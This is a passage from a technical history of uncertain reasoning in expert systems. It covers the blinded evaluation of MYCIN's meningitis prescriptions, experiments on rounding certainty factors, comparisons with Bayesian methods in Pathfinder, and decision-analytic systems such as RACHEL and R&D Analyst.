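In the best-known test of Mycin's advice, Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared the program with nine human prescribers (*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, *Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1979). The 1984 book reprints an edited version, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, with the full scores. Results were encouraging in an earlier evaluation on blood infections, but its judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment.

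For the new study, a physician who didn't know how Mycin worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections, with no more than three viral ones. Mycin and eight people at Stanford (five infectious-disease faculty members, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) prescribed from the same written summaries, which stopped at the point where treatment began. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.

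Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They saw them in random order and in a standard format, and didn't know that one prescriber was a computer. Each judge first wrote a prescription for the case, then rated the ten others as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The first two ratings count as acceptable here:

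| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mycin | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
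| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

Mycin came first, but its lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80, on ten cases. This is good evidence that the program prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists, but weak evidence that it prescribed better. Everyone's low scores also reflect how much experts disagree. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, Mycin and four of the judges chose penicillin. The other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and rejected Mycin's choice.

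Mycin's other two failures to win a majority were similar, in that it prescribed penicillin alone and most judges preferred two drugs. The program may have been too sure of the organism, or it may have been right about the odds and the judges more cautious. We can't tell which from the ratings. The county hospital's own doctors followed the opposite policy. They never missed a treatable organism, but they used two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

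The study tested the rules, the questions, the choice of drugs and the certainty factors together, so a good score can't be credited to any one of them. Yu and colleagues attributed Mycin's success to its detailed, up-to-date knowledge, the clinical experience behind its rules, and its systematic approach, which kept it from overlooking rare diseases. They don't mention certainty factors. One of their examples suggests why the exact numbers might not have mattered much. A patient's purpura, a rash of purple spots, was an important clue to meningococcal meningitis. But if the doctor had overlooked the rash, Mycin would still have recommended treatment for meningococcus because of the patient's age and spinal fluid findings.

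### Rounding the certainty factors

Clancey and a colleague, Greg Cooper, tested the numbers separately in 1979. They reran the same ten meningitis cases after rounding the certainty factors in all the rules to coarser scales. With five intervals, for instance, every number became a multiple of 0.2. They left the combining functions alone, so the program could still reach intermediate values when it combined rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the results:

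| Intervals | Values allowed | Same organisms and drugs | Different organisms | Different organisms and drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | multiples of 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | multiples of 0.2 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The last column appears to be a subset of the one before it, since the two middle columns add up to ten in every row. With three intervals, half of the patients kept the same list of organisms and nine kept the same drugs. With two intervals, only one patient kept the same list, but seven would still have received the same drugs.

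Clancey had expected something like this from the way Mycin used its rules. Its chains of reasoning were short and often started from certain conditions, so multiplying certainty factors along them changed little. Most conclusions also rested on a single rule, so parallel combination mattered for only a few important questions, such as the organism's identity. Many of the remaining errors did not affect the final choice of drugs because one drug often covers several organisms. If rounding replaced one organism on the list with another that responds to the same drug, the prescription stayed the same.

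The first two rows of the table are a milder test than they appear, because the most common values in Mycin's rules, apart from certainty, were 0.8 and 0.2, and a scale of ten or five intervals leaves both unchanged. The two-interval scale is far more severe. It rounds 0.8 to 1 and 0.2 to 0, so strong evidence is treated as proof and weak evidence is ignored. Seven prescriptions stayed the same even on this scale, which is the most striking result of the experiment.

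The chapter concludes that Mycin's certainty factors could change by 0.2 in either direction without much effect on its results, and that the rules were therefore not finely tuned. This slightly overstates the case for organisms, because the three-interval scale changes no number by more than 0.17, yet it changed half of the organism lists. The conclusion holds up better for drugs, though only for ten cases.

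The rounding experiment also can't show that the combining functions were sound, because Clancey and Cooper compared Mycin's output with its original output, not with the correct diagnosis. If two rules counted the same clue twice, they would still have done so with rounded numbers, and the output would have looked stable. So the experiment supports using rough numbers in Mycin's rules but doesn't test the assumption that the evidence was independent.

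Three years before the experiment, Yu had objected to the idea that the numbers hardly mattered. During the argument over weak rules in February 1976, Clancey wrote that even large changes in a certainty factor made no difference to which rules succeeded, as long as it stayed above the threshold of 0.2. Yu replied that this was certainly not true of the meningitis rules. Clancey answered that his claim was only about whether rules ran and succeeded, and only for numbers above the threshold.

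Yu had reason to worry, because many of these rules worked only by adding up small values. The three-interval scale rounds 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 to 0, so any rules that still had those values in 1979 would have had no effect in the experiment. With that scale, the number of changed organism lists rose from two to five, which fits Yu's objection, but the number of changed prescriptions stayed at one.

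### Small sets of rules

By the mid-1980s, many AI researchers believed that a program's conclusions hardly depended on how it handled uncertainty. Wise and Henrion (2013), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, found no experiments that had tested this belief, so they proposed a way to test it.

A set of rules rarely determines all the probabilities, so there is usually no single correct answer to compare with. Wise and Henrion filled the gaps with the probabilities that add the least information to what the rules state, a method called maximum entropy. They updated these probabilities on new evidence, changing them as little as possible, and used the result as the standard. Then they translated the same rules and evidence into certainty factors, ran Mycin's functions, and translated the answers back into probabilities.

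Wise and Henrion tested the methods on a set of rules for diagnosing four kinds of nuclear reactor accident. In the test they report in detail, Mycin's method was off by 0.24 on average from the correct probabilities of the intermediate conclusions. A simple probabilistic method that assumed independence was off by only 0.08, but it did worse than Mycin's on the final diagnoses. They ran four tests on this one set of rules and called the results illustrative.

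Wise's 1986 paper compared methods on 36 sets of one to twelve rules. Each method scored 1 for matching the standard exactly, 0 for doing no better than random guessing and −1 for the worst possible answers. On the sets that Wise reports, Mycin's average scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.998. A simplified probabilistic method that assumed conditional independence never scored below 0.64, even on sets where that assumption was false.

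Mycin scored lowest on a set in which several rules shared a conclusion and their evidence really was conditionally independent. It did poorly there because it ignores a rule whose condition is probably false. Wise tried a modified version that counted such a condition as evidence against the conclusion, and it scored 0.997 on that set.

On other sets the modified version did far worse than the original. Given a single rule with three conditions, it scored 0.13 where Mycin scored 0.99. Like Mycin, it looked at only one of the conditions, so when some conditions favoured a higher estimate and others a lower one, it often changed its estimate too much. Mycin left its estimate unchanged, which was closer to the correct answer. Mycin had two faults that partly cancelled each other, so correcting one increased the effect of the other. Good results from the whole program are therefore poor evidence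 that any one of its functions is right.

One could object that these comparisons hold system builders to definitions they never used, since in practice they adjusted the numbers until the program gave good answers. Wise, Perrin and colleagues (2013) therefore tuned the numbers for each method in *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*. They generated 109 small networks at random, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion, and had a computer find the best possible numbers for each method on each network. For every network they tried 25 combinations of evidence, from almost certainly false to almost certainly true.

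| Method, after tuning | Average error in probability | Largest error for any network |
|---|---|---|
| Mycin | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| PROSPECTOR | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| Weighted sum | 0.048 | 0.152 |
| Independence model | 0.006 | 0.036 |

The errors are root mean squares, which give extra weight to large errors. An average error of about 0.05 is small enough for many purposes, but Mycin's functions were no more accurate than a weighted sum, which is a very simple formula. Both methods also failed on the same networks. They work well if the effects of the two findings add up. Suppose the conclusion has a probability of 0.1 with neither finding and 0.4 with either one alone. Adding the effects gives 0.7 for both together. If the true probability is instead 0.95 or 0.4, no choice of numbers for the separate findings will make these methods accurate.

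The independence model did better because it has a separate number for each combination of findings, including the case where both are present. Mycin's developers did something similar when they grouped related findings in one rule, and Wise and colleagues acknowledge that adding such rules might have improved Mycin's score. Random networks may also contain more awkward combinations than a medical expert's rules do.

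An error of 0.05 may or may not change what a program recommends. In 1985, Tong and Shapiro studied recommendations directly with RUBRIC, a program that used weighted rules to find documents on a topic. Tong, Appelbaum and Shapiro (2013) describe the method in *A General Purpose Inference Engine for Evidential Reasoning Research*. They ran the same queries about terrorism on a small collection of Reuters news stories, changed only how the program combined its weights, and observed how retrieval changed. They argue that if two methods pick the same documents, one may as well use the easier method. The early experiments compared several methods that use a single number for uncertainty, and some seemed unsuitable. RUBRIC's options included taking the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and the product along a chain, as Mycin did.

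### Three methods in Pathfinder

The closest thing to a trial of Mycin's combining function in a large medical program came from Pathfinder, which diagnosed lymph node diseases from what a pathologist saw under the microscope. It covered 51 diseases and more than 130 features. Its developers first used a method inspired by the Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability that lets some belief stay uncommitted. They later switched to Bayes' theorem without telling their expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani. After a few cases, Nathwani asked what they had done to the program and called it fantastic.

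Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, followed this up with a formal test in the 1980s. All three methods started from the same probabilities, which Nathwani had supplied:

- Simple Bayes assumed that findings were independent given each disease.
- The odds-likelihood method multiplied likelihood ratios and so also assumed independence given that the disease was absent. It is Mycin's parallel combination under Heckerman's reading of certainty factors, with the results rescaled to add up to 1.
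- The group's original method, which Heckerman calls naive Dempster–Shafer, took the probability of the disease given each finding alone and combined these with Mycin's function for supporting evidence.

Heckerman randomly selected 26 cases, each with a different diagnosis, from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, and dropped two because the recorded findings were confusing. A resident examined the slides and entered the findings. Nathwani then rated each method's output from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced it.

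A second measure asked how much harm the errors would do. Nathwani judged how bad it would be to have each disease and receive each possible diagnosis, in units of a one-in-a-million chance of death, called micromorts. Taking needless antibiotics for a few weeks came to about 10 micromorts. Mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection is vastly worse, because the delay cuts the chance of a cure from 90% to below 20%. The loss in the table is the average harm beyond that of the best diagnosis available, judged by Nathwani's own probabilities:

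| Method | Nathwani's rating | Best diagnosis chosen (of 24) | Average loss in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

Nathwani preferred simple Bayes to the odds-likelihood method, but the choice made no difference to the patients, and the statistical evidence for the preference is weak (significance level 0.07). The naive method was much worse on both measures. Using it instead of simple Bayes was equivalent to accepting about a 1 in 100 extra risk of death.

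The first two methods can produce different numbers but lead to the same advice, as in this invented case, which is similar to one in the paper. Three diseases are equally likely, and each of ten findings occurs in 80% of patients with the first, 60% with the second and 20% with the third. If all ten are present, simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 0.95. The odds-likelihood method gives it only 0.57, because it compares each disease with the other two as a group, and in that comparison the findings also raise the odds of the second disease. A doctor would find 0.57 much less helpful than 0.95, but both methods rank the first disease as the most likely.

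The naive method's failure is relevant to Mycin because the method combined posterior probabilities as if they were changes in belief, and the questions put to Mycin's experts contained the same confusion. Each finding's figure already included the disease's prior probability, so the method counted that prior again with every finding. It also could not count evidence against a disease. A finding that ruled out a disease contributed 0 and left its score unchanged, and Heckerman suspects that this did more damage than the repeated counting of priors. Mycin did have rules with negative certainty factors, so the naive method's rating of 0.03 does not measure Mycin's performance. The rating does show that the choice of method can matter a great deal in a real program, even when the expert's probabilities are the same.

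The test was limited because it covered a single field of medicine, and Nathwani supplied the probabilities, rated the results and set the standard for the best diagnosis. In 20 of the 24 cases, the findings were so informative that simple Bayes put at least 95% of the probability on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so a subtler method could do little to improve the decision.

In five cases Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood method. Heckerman traces these to findings that were related in ways the program didn't represent. Both methods counted such evidence more than once, but the odds-likelihood method also tended to flatten its answers, which partly offset the overcounting. Pathfinder's builders later replaced simple Bayes with a belief network that represented the relations among findings. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) reports a comparison, based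 on decision theory, in which the gain in accuracy was well worth the extra work.

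## How does a decision system move uncertainty from the rules to the solved model?

In the Pathfinder test, one set of numbers gave the probability of each disease, and another measured the harm of each wrong diagnosis in micromorts. Mycin used certainty factors for both. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, some certainty factors were plain statistics from published studies, such as those linking a patient's age to the cause of meningitis. But most mixed probability with the costs and benefits of treatment, and critics complained that these costs and benefits were "buried" in the number.

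The group's example is the rule that gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight in burned patients and left out several other organisms that can infect a burn. Other rules added weight to a dangerous organism once it was among Mycin's hypotheses. One applied if *Pseudomonas* was already a hypothesis and the patient had ecthyma gangrenosum, a kind of skin lesion. Doubt about a rule had to go into the same number as the rule's strength. If an author was 90% sure that a link had a strength of 0.5, the 90% either changed the 0.5 or was not recorded.

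Nobody can separate such a number into its parts. If a new drug made *Pseudomonas* easy to treat, the extra weight for danger should be removed, but the rule doesn't record how much of the number that weight makes up. Disagreements also become hard to settle. In 1976 Ken Vosti, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford, warned Jan Aikins that even if Stanford's specialists agreed on the certainty factors, specialists on the East Coast probably wouldn't. The two groups couldn't tell from a mixed number whether they disagreed about bacteria or about how cautiously to treat.

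The Mycin group saw part of the problem. During the argument over Yu's meningitis rules, Shortliffe suggested separating the question of which organism a patient had from which organisms the treatment should cover. Buchanan wanted this done quickly, partly because it would clarify the basis of the program's recommendations. Even with this change, a single certainty factor for "cover this organism" would still have had to reflect both the chance of the infection and the harm of missing it.

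### Keeping probability and cost apart

Decision theory uses separate numbers for how likely an outcome is and how much a person values it. The second number is called the outcome's utility. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability if the person takes that option. The theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility. *From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) gives the usual justification, which is that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, there is a utility function for which the preferred option always has the highest expected utility.

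Suppose that an untreated infection costs a patient 100 units of harm, and that a treatment costs 5 units in side effects and always works. (Costs are utilities with the sign reversed, so the aim is now the lowest expected cost.) If the probability of infection is *p*, leaving the patient untreated has an expected cost of 100*p*, and treatment costs 5 whether the infection is there or not. So the doctor should treat if

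$$100p > 5, \quad \text{or } p > 0.05$$

A finding now turns up with a likelihood ratio of 4. Its effect on the advice depends on how common the infection was among patients like this one:

| Prior probability | Posterior probability | Expected cost if untreated | Cost of treatment | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11% | 11 | 5 | treat |
| 1.3% | 5% | 5 | 5 | either |
| 0.5% | 2% | 2 | 5 | don't treat |

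Under Heckerman's interpretation, the finding has a certainty factor of 0.75 in every row. A program that has only this number can't give the right advice to both the first patient and the last.

When Mycin's rules did not account for how common an infection was, Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991) point out in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, it used certainty factors in place of the infections' relative probabilities, in effect treating all of them as equally common before seeing the evidence. Disease prevalence often differs by a factor of ten, a hundred or more, and doctors usually know roughly how common each disease is. Infectious mononucleosis is fairly common and Hodgkin's disease is rare, but the two can look alike in a lymph node biopsy, so ignoring how common each disease is can change the treatment.

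Costs cause similar trouble if the rule's author has to include them in the strength of the evidence. Suppose the infection turns out to be three times as harmful as the doctor thought. If costs and probabilities are kept separate, the cost of leaving the infection untreated rises from 100 to 300, the threshold drops to 1.7%, and the patient at 2% should now get the treatment. In a program with a fixed threshold of 5%, the rule's author can get the same result only by exaggerating the finding, raising its likelihood ratio from 4 to about 10.5 and therefore its certainty factor from 0.75 to 0.90.

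The exaggeration works for this one rule, but a second, independent finding of the same strength would need the same exaggeration, and the program would then count the danger twice. Two findings with a ratio of 4 raise a prior of 0.5% to 7%, while two with a ratio of 10.5 raise it to 36%. Either probability leads to treatment, but a doctor who saw 36% might stop looking for other causes.

### Influence diagrams

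An influence diagram is a belief network that also represents a person's options and preferences. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) traces the method to 1973, when decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. They wanted to see whether more intelligence work there would be worth the resources.

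Rectangles in the diagram stand for decisions, ovals for uncertain variables, and a diamond for the person's utility. An arrow into an oval means the same as in a belief network. An arrow into the diamond means that the utility depends on the variable, and an arrow into a rectangle means that the person will know the variable's value when making the decision.

The infection problem needs four nodes. An arrow runs from the infection to the finding, since the infection causes it. Another runs from the finding to the decision to treat, because the doctor sees the result before deciding. The infection and the decision both have arrows into the diamond. No arrow runs from the infection to the decision, because the doctor never observes the infection directly.

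To solve the diagram, a program works out the best option for everything the person might know at the time. The result is a policy and not just a single act. Suppose the finding is present in 80% of infected patients and 20% of others, which gives the ratio of 4. If the prior is 3%, the best policy is to treat when the finding is present and otherwise not. About 22% of such patients have the finding and pay 5 for treatment, and 0.6% have the infection without the finding and pay 100, so the average cost is

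$$0.218 \times 5 + 0.006 \times 100 = 1.69$$

Without the finding, the doctor's best option is to leave everyone untreated, at an average loss of 3. Looking for the finding is therefore worth up to 1.31 per patient. If the prior is 0.5%, it is worth nothing, because the doctor wouldn't treat the patient whatever the result. Mycin dropped a line of questions if the evidence couldn't exceed a certainty factor of 0.2. With an influence diagram, one can instead calculate whether the answer could change the doctor's decision and how much that would help.

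Real diagrams are larger, such as the one Henrion and colleagues print for a patient with heart disease. It has two decisions, whether to have an angiogram (an imaging test of the arteries) and whether to have bypass surgery. An arrow runs from the test result to the surgery decision. The diamond depends on years of life, quality of life and money, and quality of life depends partly on future chest pain. How the patient trades these off is a separate judgement from how likely the surgery is to prevent a heart attack, and different people can make the two judgements.

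At first, analysts drew influence diagrams to clarify a problem and then converted them into decision trees, which spell out every sequence of choices and events. By the mid-1980s, algorithms could solve the diagrams directly, so a program that could build a diagram could also get a recommendation from it.

### Formulating, solving and clarifying

In *Exact Reasoning About Uncertainty*, Holtzman and Breese (1985) proposed building expert systems around this method. Both worked in Stanford's Department of Engineering-Economic Systems and had a background in decision analysis, the practice of applying decision theory to real choices. They thought that people stuck on a decision usually lack a good model of it, and that solving the model is seldom the main obstacle.

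Holtzman and Breese describe decision analysis as three stages that an analyst and a client can repeat several times. The analyst and client first formulate the decision by building a formal model of it, then solve the model to find out which option it implies, and finally clarify the result by interpreting it as a guide to real action. Holtzman and Breese match these stages to what an expert system does when it forms a theory of a case, draws inferences and explains itself.

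Formulating a decision model is hard because people include too much. Holtzman and Breese observed that almost anyone can list issues relevant to a decision, but even experienced people are bad at picking out the ones that matter to a particular person. Their example is buying a car. Whether its parts come in metric or English sizes is relevant, but a buyer who never does repairs can ignore that and should look at the fuel consumption. A model-builder who doesn't know the buyer's preferences can't tell which of these to leave out. Holtzman and Breese considered this a basic flaw in most expert systems for decision support, because their models were built before the decision-maker was known.

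The main tool for pruning is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies a number over its plausible range and checks whether the recommendation changes. In the infection example, if a doctor is unsure whether the prior is 2% or 4%, the posterior is between 7.5% and 14%. The advice is to treat in either case, so there is no point in refining the estimate. If the doubt is between 1% and 2%, the posterior runs from 3.9% to 7.5% and the advice changes within that range, so a better estimate is worth some effort. Holtzman and Breese wanted analysts to do this while they build the model, not only as a check at the end.

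They also required that the principle behind a recommendation be explicit, so that the person can examine it and accept or reject it. Maximising expected utility is such a principle. Mycin cut its list of organisms at the largest gap between certainty factors. This method is harder to defend in these terms, because the gap between two organisms has no fixed relation to the harm of leaving one of them untreated.

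### A consultation with RACHEL

Holtzman's 1985 dissertation, *Intelligent Decision Systems*, applied the proposal in RACHEL, an experimental program that helped infertile couples choose a medical treatment. Most of the program's work was formulating the couple's decision.

A consultation began with the couple's preferences. RACHEL chose one of several outline preference models based on the major features of the case, then filled it in with the couple's own information. This model contained no uncertainty and determined only how good or bad each outcome would be for them. For example, a hypothetical couple want a child and dislike the idea of surgery, but they have good insurance and don't mind what the treatment costs. Their preference model includes having a child and undergoing surgery, but leaves out money.

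In the second phase, RACHEL worked out how probable these outcomes were under each treatment the couple were considering. It nearly always did this by building an influence diagram for the couple, with probabilities included. The program stored its medical knowledge as pieces of influence diagrams and built the couple's diagram as its rules ran. Henrion and colleagues describe these rules as deterministic, so the rules had nothing like a certainty factor.

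For the invented couple, if surgery on the fallopian tubes is an option, one rule might add a node to the diagram for whether the tubes are open afterwards, with an arrow from that node to pregnancy. Since the couple don't mind the cost, no rule adds a node for the length of the hospital stay just to work out the bill, so nobody has to estimate how long the stay will be. It makes sense to begin with preferences because they determine which outcomes need probabilities.

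RACHEL then solved the diagram and recommended a treatment, and the couple could examine the model, change it and solve it again. Suppose surgery offers a 40% chance of a child and drug treatment 25%. The couple rate a child at 100, and count surgery as a loss of 10 and the drugs as a loss of 5. Surgery has an expected utility of 40 − 10, or 30, and drug treatment has 25 − 5, or 20, so the program recommends surgery. If the couple then decide that they understated how much they dread an operation and raise its loss to 25, the expected utility of surgery falls to 15 and the program recommends the drugs. The recommendation changes at a loss of 20. The couple may find that figure more useful than either recommendation, since they only have to decide whether their own loss from surgery is above or below it.

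RACHEL is evidence that a program can build a model for an individual case and solve it. Holtzman and Breese call it a pilot-level system and report no trial of its advice, whereas eight specialists judged Mycin's prescriptions in a blinded comparison.

### What is left for a rule to do

RACHEL's rules look much like Mycin's on the page, since both have conditions and a conclusion, but they do a different job:

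| | Mycin | RACHEL |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion of a rule | a hypothesis is more or less credible | the model should contain a certain piece |
| Place of the doubt | the rule's certainty factor | the probabilities in the model |
| Place of the costs | partly the same certainty factor | the couple's utilities |
| Time at which evidence combines | as each rule succeeds | when the program solves the model |

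The last row matters most for the errors in combining rules. Each time a Mycin rule succeeded, the program merged its contribution into a running total and kept only the total. It couldn't go back when later evidence showed that two contributions came from one source, or that an earthquake explained the alarm. A program that only assembles a diagram doesn't have to draw conclusions along the way. It calculates after all the arrows are in place, and the ordinary rules of probability then handle shared sources and rival causes, as in any belief network, so parallel and serial combination are no longer needed.

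An author's doubt about a link also has a definite place. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a finding turns up in 80% of infected patients, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it has nothing to do with the infection, in which case it turns up in 20% of them, as it does in everyone else. The probability to put in the table is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 3.7. An author of a Mycin rule had to make this sort of adjustment by feel, and nobody reading the rule could tell whether the author had made it. (A doubt about whether the finding belongs in the model at all is another matter, because the model has no number for it.)

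Holtzman and Breese don't draw this contrast with Mycin. They list Shortliffe and Buchanan's 1975 paper in their references but never discuss certainty factors. Holtzman came closer in a later paper. *R&D Analyst* (Regan and Holtzman, 1992) gives two reasons for research on decision systems of this kind: traditional expert systems couldn't handle uncertainty effectively, and the numbers in non-probabilistic methods were hard to interpret. The second complaint fits certainty factors well, because so many things went into them.

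### Lindley and the sure loss

A program could build its model with rules and still use a non-probabilistic measure of uncertainty inside the model. Holtzman and Breese argue against this with a 1982 result by the statistician Dennis Lindley. As they report it, Lindley showed under very weak assumptions that any such measure is inadmissible, meaning that in some situations its advice would be certain to leave the person worse off. They name two such measures, Dempster–Shafer theory and fuzzy sets, the latter of which let a thing belong to a category such as "tall" to some degree.

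Lindley's argument imagines a person who states a number for each of several uncertain events and then pays a penalty on each, depending on whether it happened. The penalties add up. A simple penalty is the square of the distance between the stated number and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In the display that van Melle reproduces, Mycin gave one organism a certainty factor of 0.74 for E. coli and 0.7 for bacteroides. If someone stated those figures as degrees of belief, they would do worse than a person who stated 0.52 and 0.48, whatever the organism turned out to be:

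| Actual organism | Penalty for 0.74 and 0.70 | Penalty for 0.52 and 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| E. coli | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Bacteroides | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Something else | 1.04 | 0.50 |

The first pair of numbers fails because they add up to more than 1. Lindley showed that the problem doesn't depend on squaring. For a wide range of penalties, either a fixed formula converts a person's numbers into probabilities, or some other set of numbers would have received a lower penalty in every case.

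This argument is less damaging to certainty factors than the table suggests. Certainty factors were meant as changes in belief, and on Heckerman's reading a certainty factor and a prior together give a probability, which Lindley does not object to. But Mycin could not have made that conversion, because it had no explicit priors and chose drugs directly from certainty factors. The argument also shows only that bad cases exist, and they may be rare. Experiments like those on Mycin and Pathfinder would have to measure how often they come up in medicine.

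A supporter of the Dempster–Shafer theory can object to Lindley's requirement of one number per event. The theory uses two, one for how far the evidence supports the event and a higher one for how far the evidence leaves it possible. Someone with no evidence can answer 0 and 1, and a penalty on single numbers can't score that answer. So the assumptions are "very weak" only to someone who already accepts that one number is enough. This is a strong objection about how to describe evidence, but it helps less with decisions, because a doctor has to treat or not treat. If the range for the infection runs from 2% to 11%, it includes the 5% threshold, and the doctor needs some further principle to choose.

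Other defenders argued from psychology that people depart from probability theory in consistent ways, so certainty factors or fuzzy sets might be closer to how experts think. Henrion and colleagues answer that there was virtually no evidence that either describes human reasoning better. The experiment by Shultz and colleagues doesn't help the defenders much, since people's answers fitted Mycin's function no better than another rescaling of the likelihood ratio. Henrion and colleagues add that decision analysis is supposed to improve on unaided judgement, just as a pocket calculator is useful because people are bad at arithmetic. This argument won't satisfy someone who wants a program that doctors can follow, which was one of the Mycin group's aims.

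Holtzman and Breese also argued that decision analysts had spent years working out how to get probabilities and preferences from people, and that they knew of nothing comparable for the other methods. One tool is the probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector and a pointer. The analyst asks the expert whether the event is more or less probable than the pointer landing on the colour, then changes the size of the sector until the expert can't say which is more probable. This gives a probability without the expert having to name a number, and Mycin had no such procedure for its certainty factors.

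### Programs that assemble the model

A decision analyst builds a model for one decision and then usually throws it away. Wellman and colleagues explain why a program that advises many people can't just store that model. Their example is an airline that sees smoke coming from an engine and must choose between replacing the engine at once and trying to repair it on the aircraft. Replacement costs more, but a failed repair delays the flight. The chance of a delay depends on the time to departure, the spare parts at that airport, the age and type of the aircraft, and the mechanics' other work. An analyst modeling one flight can take these factors as given, but a model for every flight would have to include them all, along with whatever matters at other airports.

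If the cases differ only in a few quantities, the builder can leave blanks in a fixed model for the user to fill in. Wellman and colleagues describe Holtzman's work as going a step further, using rules to help set the numbers and choose among ready-made pieces of a model. Wellman and colleagues themselves wanted programs that derive a new model for each case from general knowledge.

Breese had worked on this in a Stanford thesis, *Knowledge representation and inference in intelligent decision systems*. Breese acknowledges that rule-based systems had succeeded on well-structured, well-understood decisions, but argues for decision theory where there is more uncertainty and the best choice depends on one person's beliefs and preferences. Breese also extends formal logic so that the same language can express facts, probabilities and choices.

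Breese's program ALTERID combines logic and probability in this way. Some of its statements are plain rules that hold without exception. Others give the probabilities of an effect for each state of its cause, and a third kind marks a variable as a decision and lists what the person will know when making it. A statement about smoke from the engines of one type of aircraft, the DC-10, has this table:

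| | Heavy smoke | Moderate smoke | No smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing fault | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| No bearing fault | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

ALTERID's statements contain numbers, unlike RACHEL's rules, but the numbers all have the same meaning and run from cause to effect. The table also covers all three reports. Dividing its top row by its bottom row gives likelihood ratios of 75 for heavy smoke, 2 for moderate smoke and about 1/18 for no smoke. In Mycin's format, these would be three rules, with certainty factors of 0.99, 0.5 and −0.94.

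To answer a user's question, ALTERID first tries to deduce the answer from the rules that have no exceptions. If that fails, it works backwards from the question through the causes, and their causes, until it reaches known facts or variables with prior probabilities. Then it works forwards from each of these to look for other known facts that might bear on the answer. If the user wants a decision, the search starts from the utility. Mycin also worked backwards from a goal, but it calculated a certainty factor for each conclusion as it reached it. ALTERID uses the search to build a model, then calculates the answer from the model. While building the model, it also tests which variables affect the utility and drops the rest.

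Assembling a model from separate statements runs into an old difficulty. One statement may give the probability of yellow skin for a patient with jaundice, and another the probability for a patient with a diseased liver. Neither covers a patient with both, so the table for yellow skin has a gap, which Wellman and colleagues call the problem of the missing cells. Robert Goldman's language FRAIL3 fills it by letting the author choose a way of combining the causes. One choice is the noisy OR, under which the probability of yellow skin from two causes with separate probabilities *p* and *q* is

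$$p + (1 - p)q$$

This is the same formula as Mycin's parallel combination. Mycin used it to merge pieces of evidence for every hypothesis in the program. FRAIL3 uses it to merge causes of an effect, but only where the author has decided that each cause works independently of the others. Otherwise, the author can pick another function for that one table.

Wellman's own program, SUDO-PLANNER, planned medical treatment without exact probabilities. Its statements recorded only whether one thing makes another more or less likely. For example, a larger aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall) is more likely to rupture, and a rupture makes death more likely. The program began with a very general model and added detail step by step, analysing the model at each stage. With enough of these statements, a model can yield a policy such as "operate if the aneurysm is larger than a certain size". The statements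 don't determine that size, so a doctor treating a real patient still needs some numbers. In 1992, Wellman and colleagues thought none of these three programs was ready for routine use.

R&D Analyst, which did reach the market, helped companies decide which research projects to fund. Regan and Holtzman say that it uses expert-system technology only to construct the model and then uses decision theory to reach the conclusion, whereas an expert system uses expert-system technology to reach the conclusion. The parts of the program that hold the knowledge each have a condition and an action, as rules do, although Regan and Holtzman don't regard them as rules in the traditional sense.

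Every consultation starts from the same five-node diagram. The diamond represents the project's net present value, which is its future profits less its costs, adjusted for the delay in receiving them. The other four nodes represent the funding decision, technical success, the research investment and the commercial contribution if the research succeeds. A manager who can give figures for the last three directly can finish almost at once. Most prefer to break them down, and the program then offers suitable components. It prompts for the investment only after the technical part is complete, because the cost depends on which tasks the project involves.

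In the example that Regan and Holtzman work through, the manager divides the project into two technical tasks and describes the first by two hurdles. The program assumes that clearing both means success, unless the manager thinks that something else could go wrong. Here the manager does, and puts the chance of success after both hurdles at 0.85. If the hurdles are independent and have probabilities of, say, 0.8 and 0.7, the first task succeeds with a probability of

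$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.85 = 0.48$$

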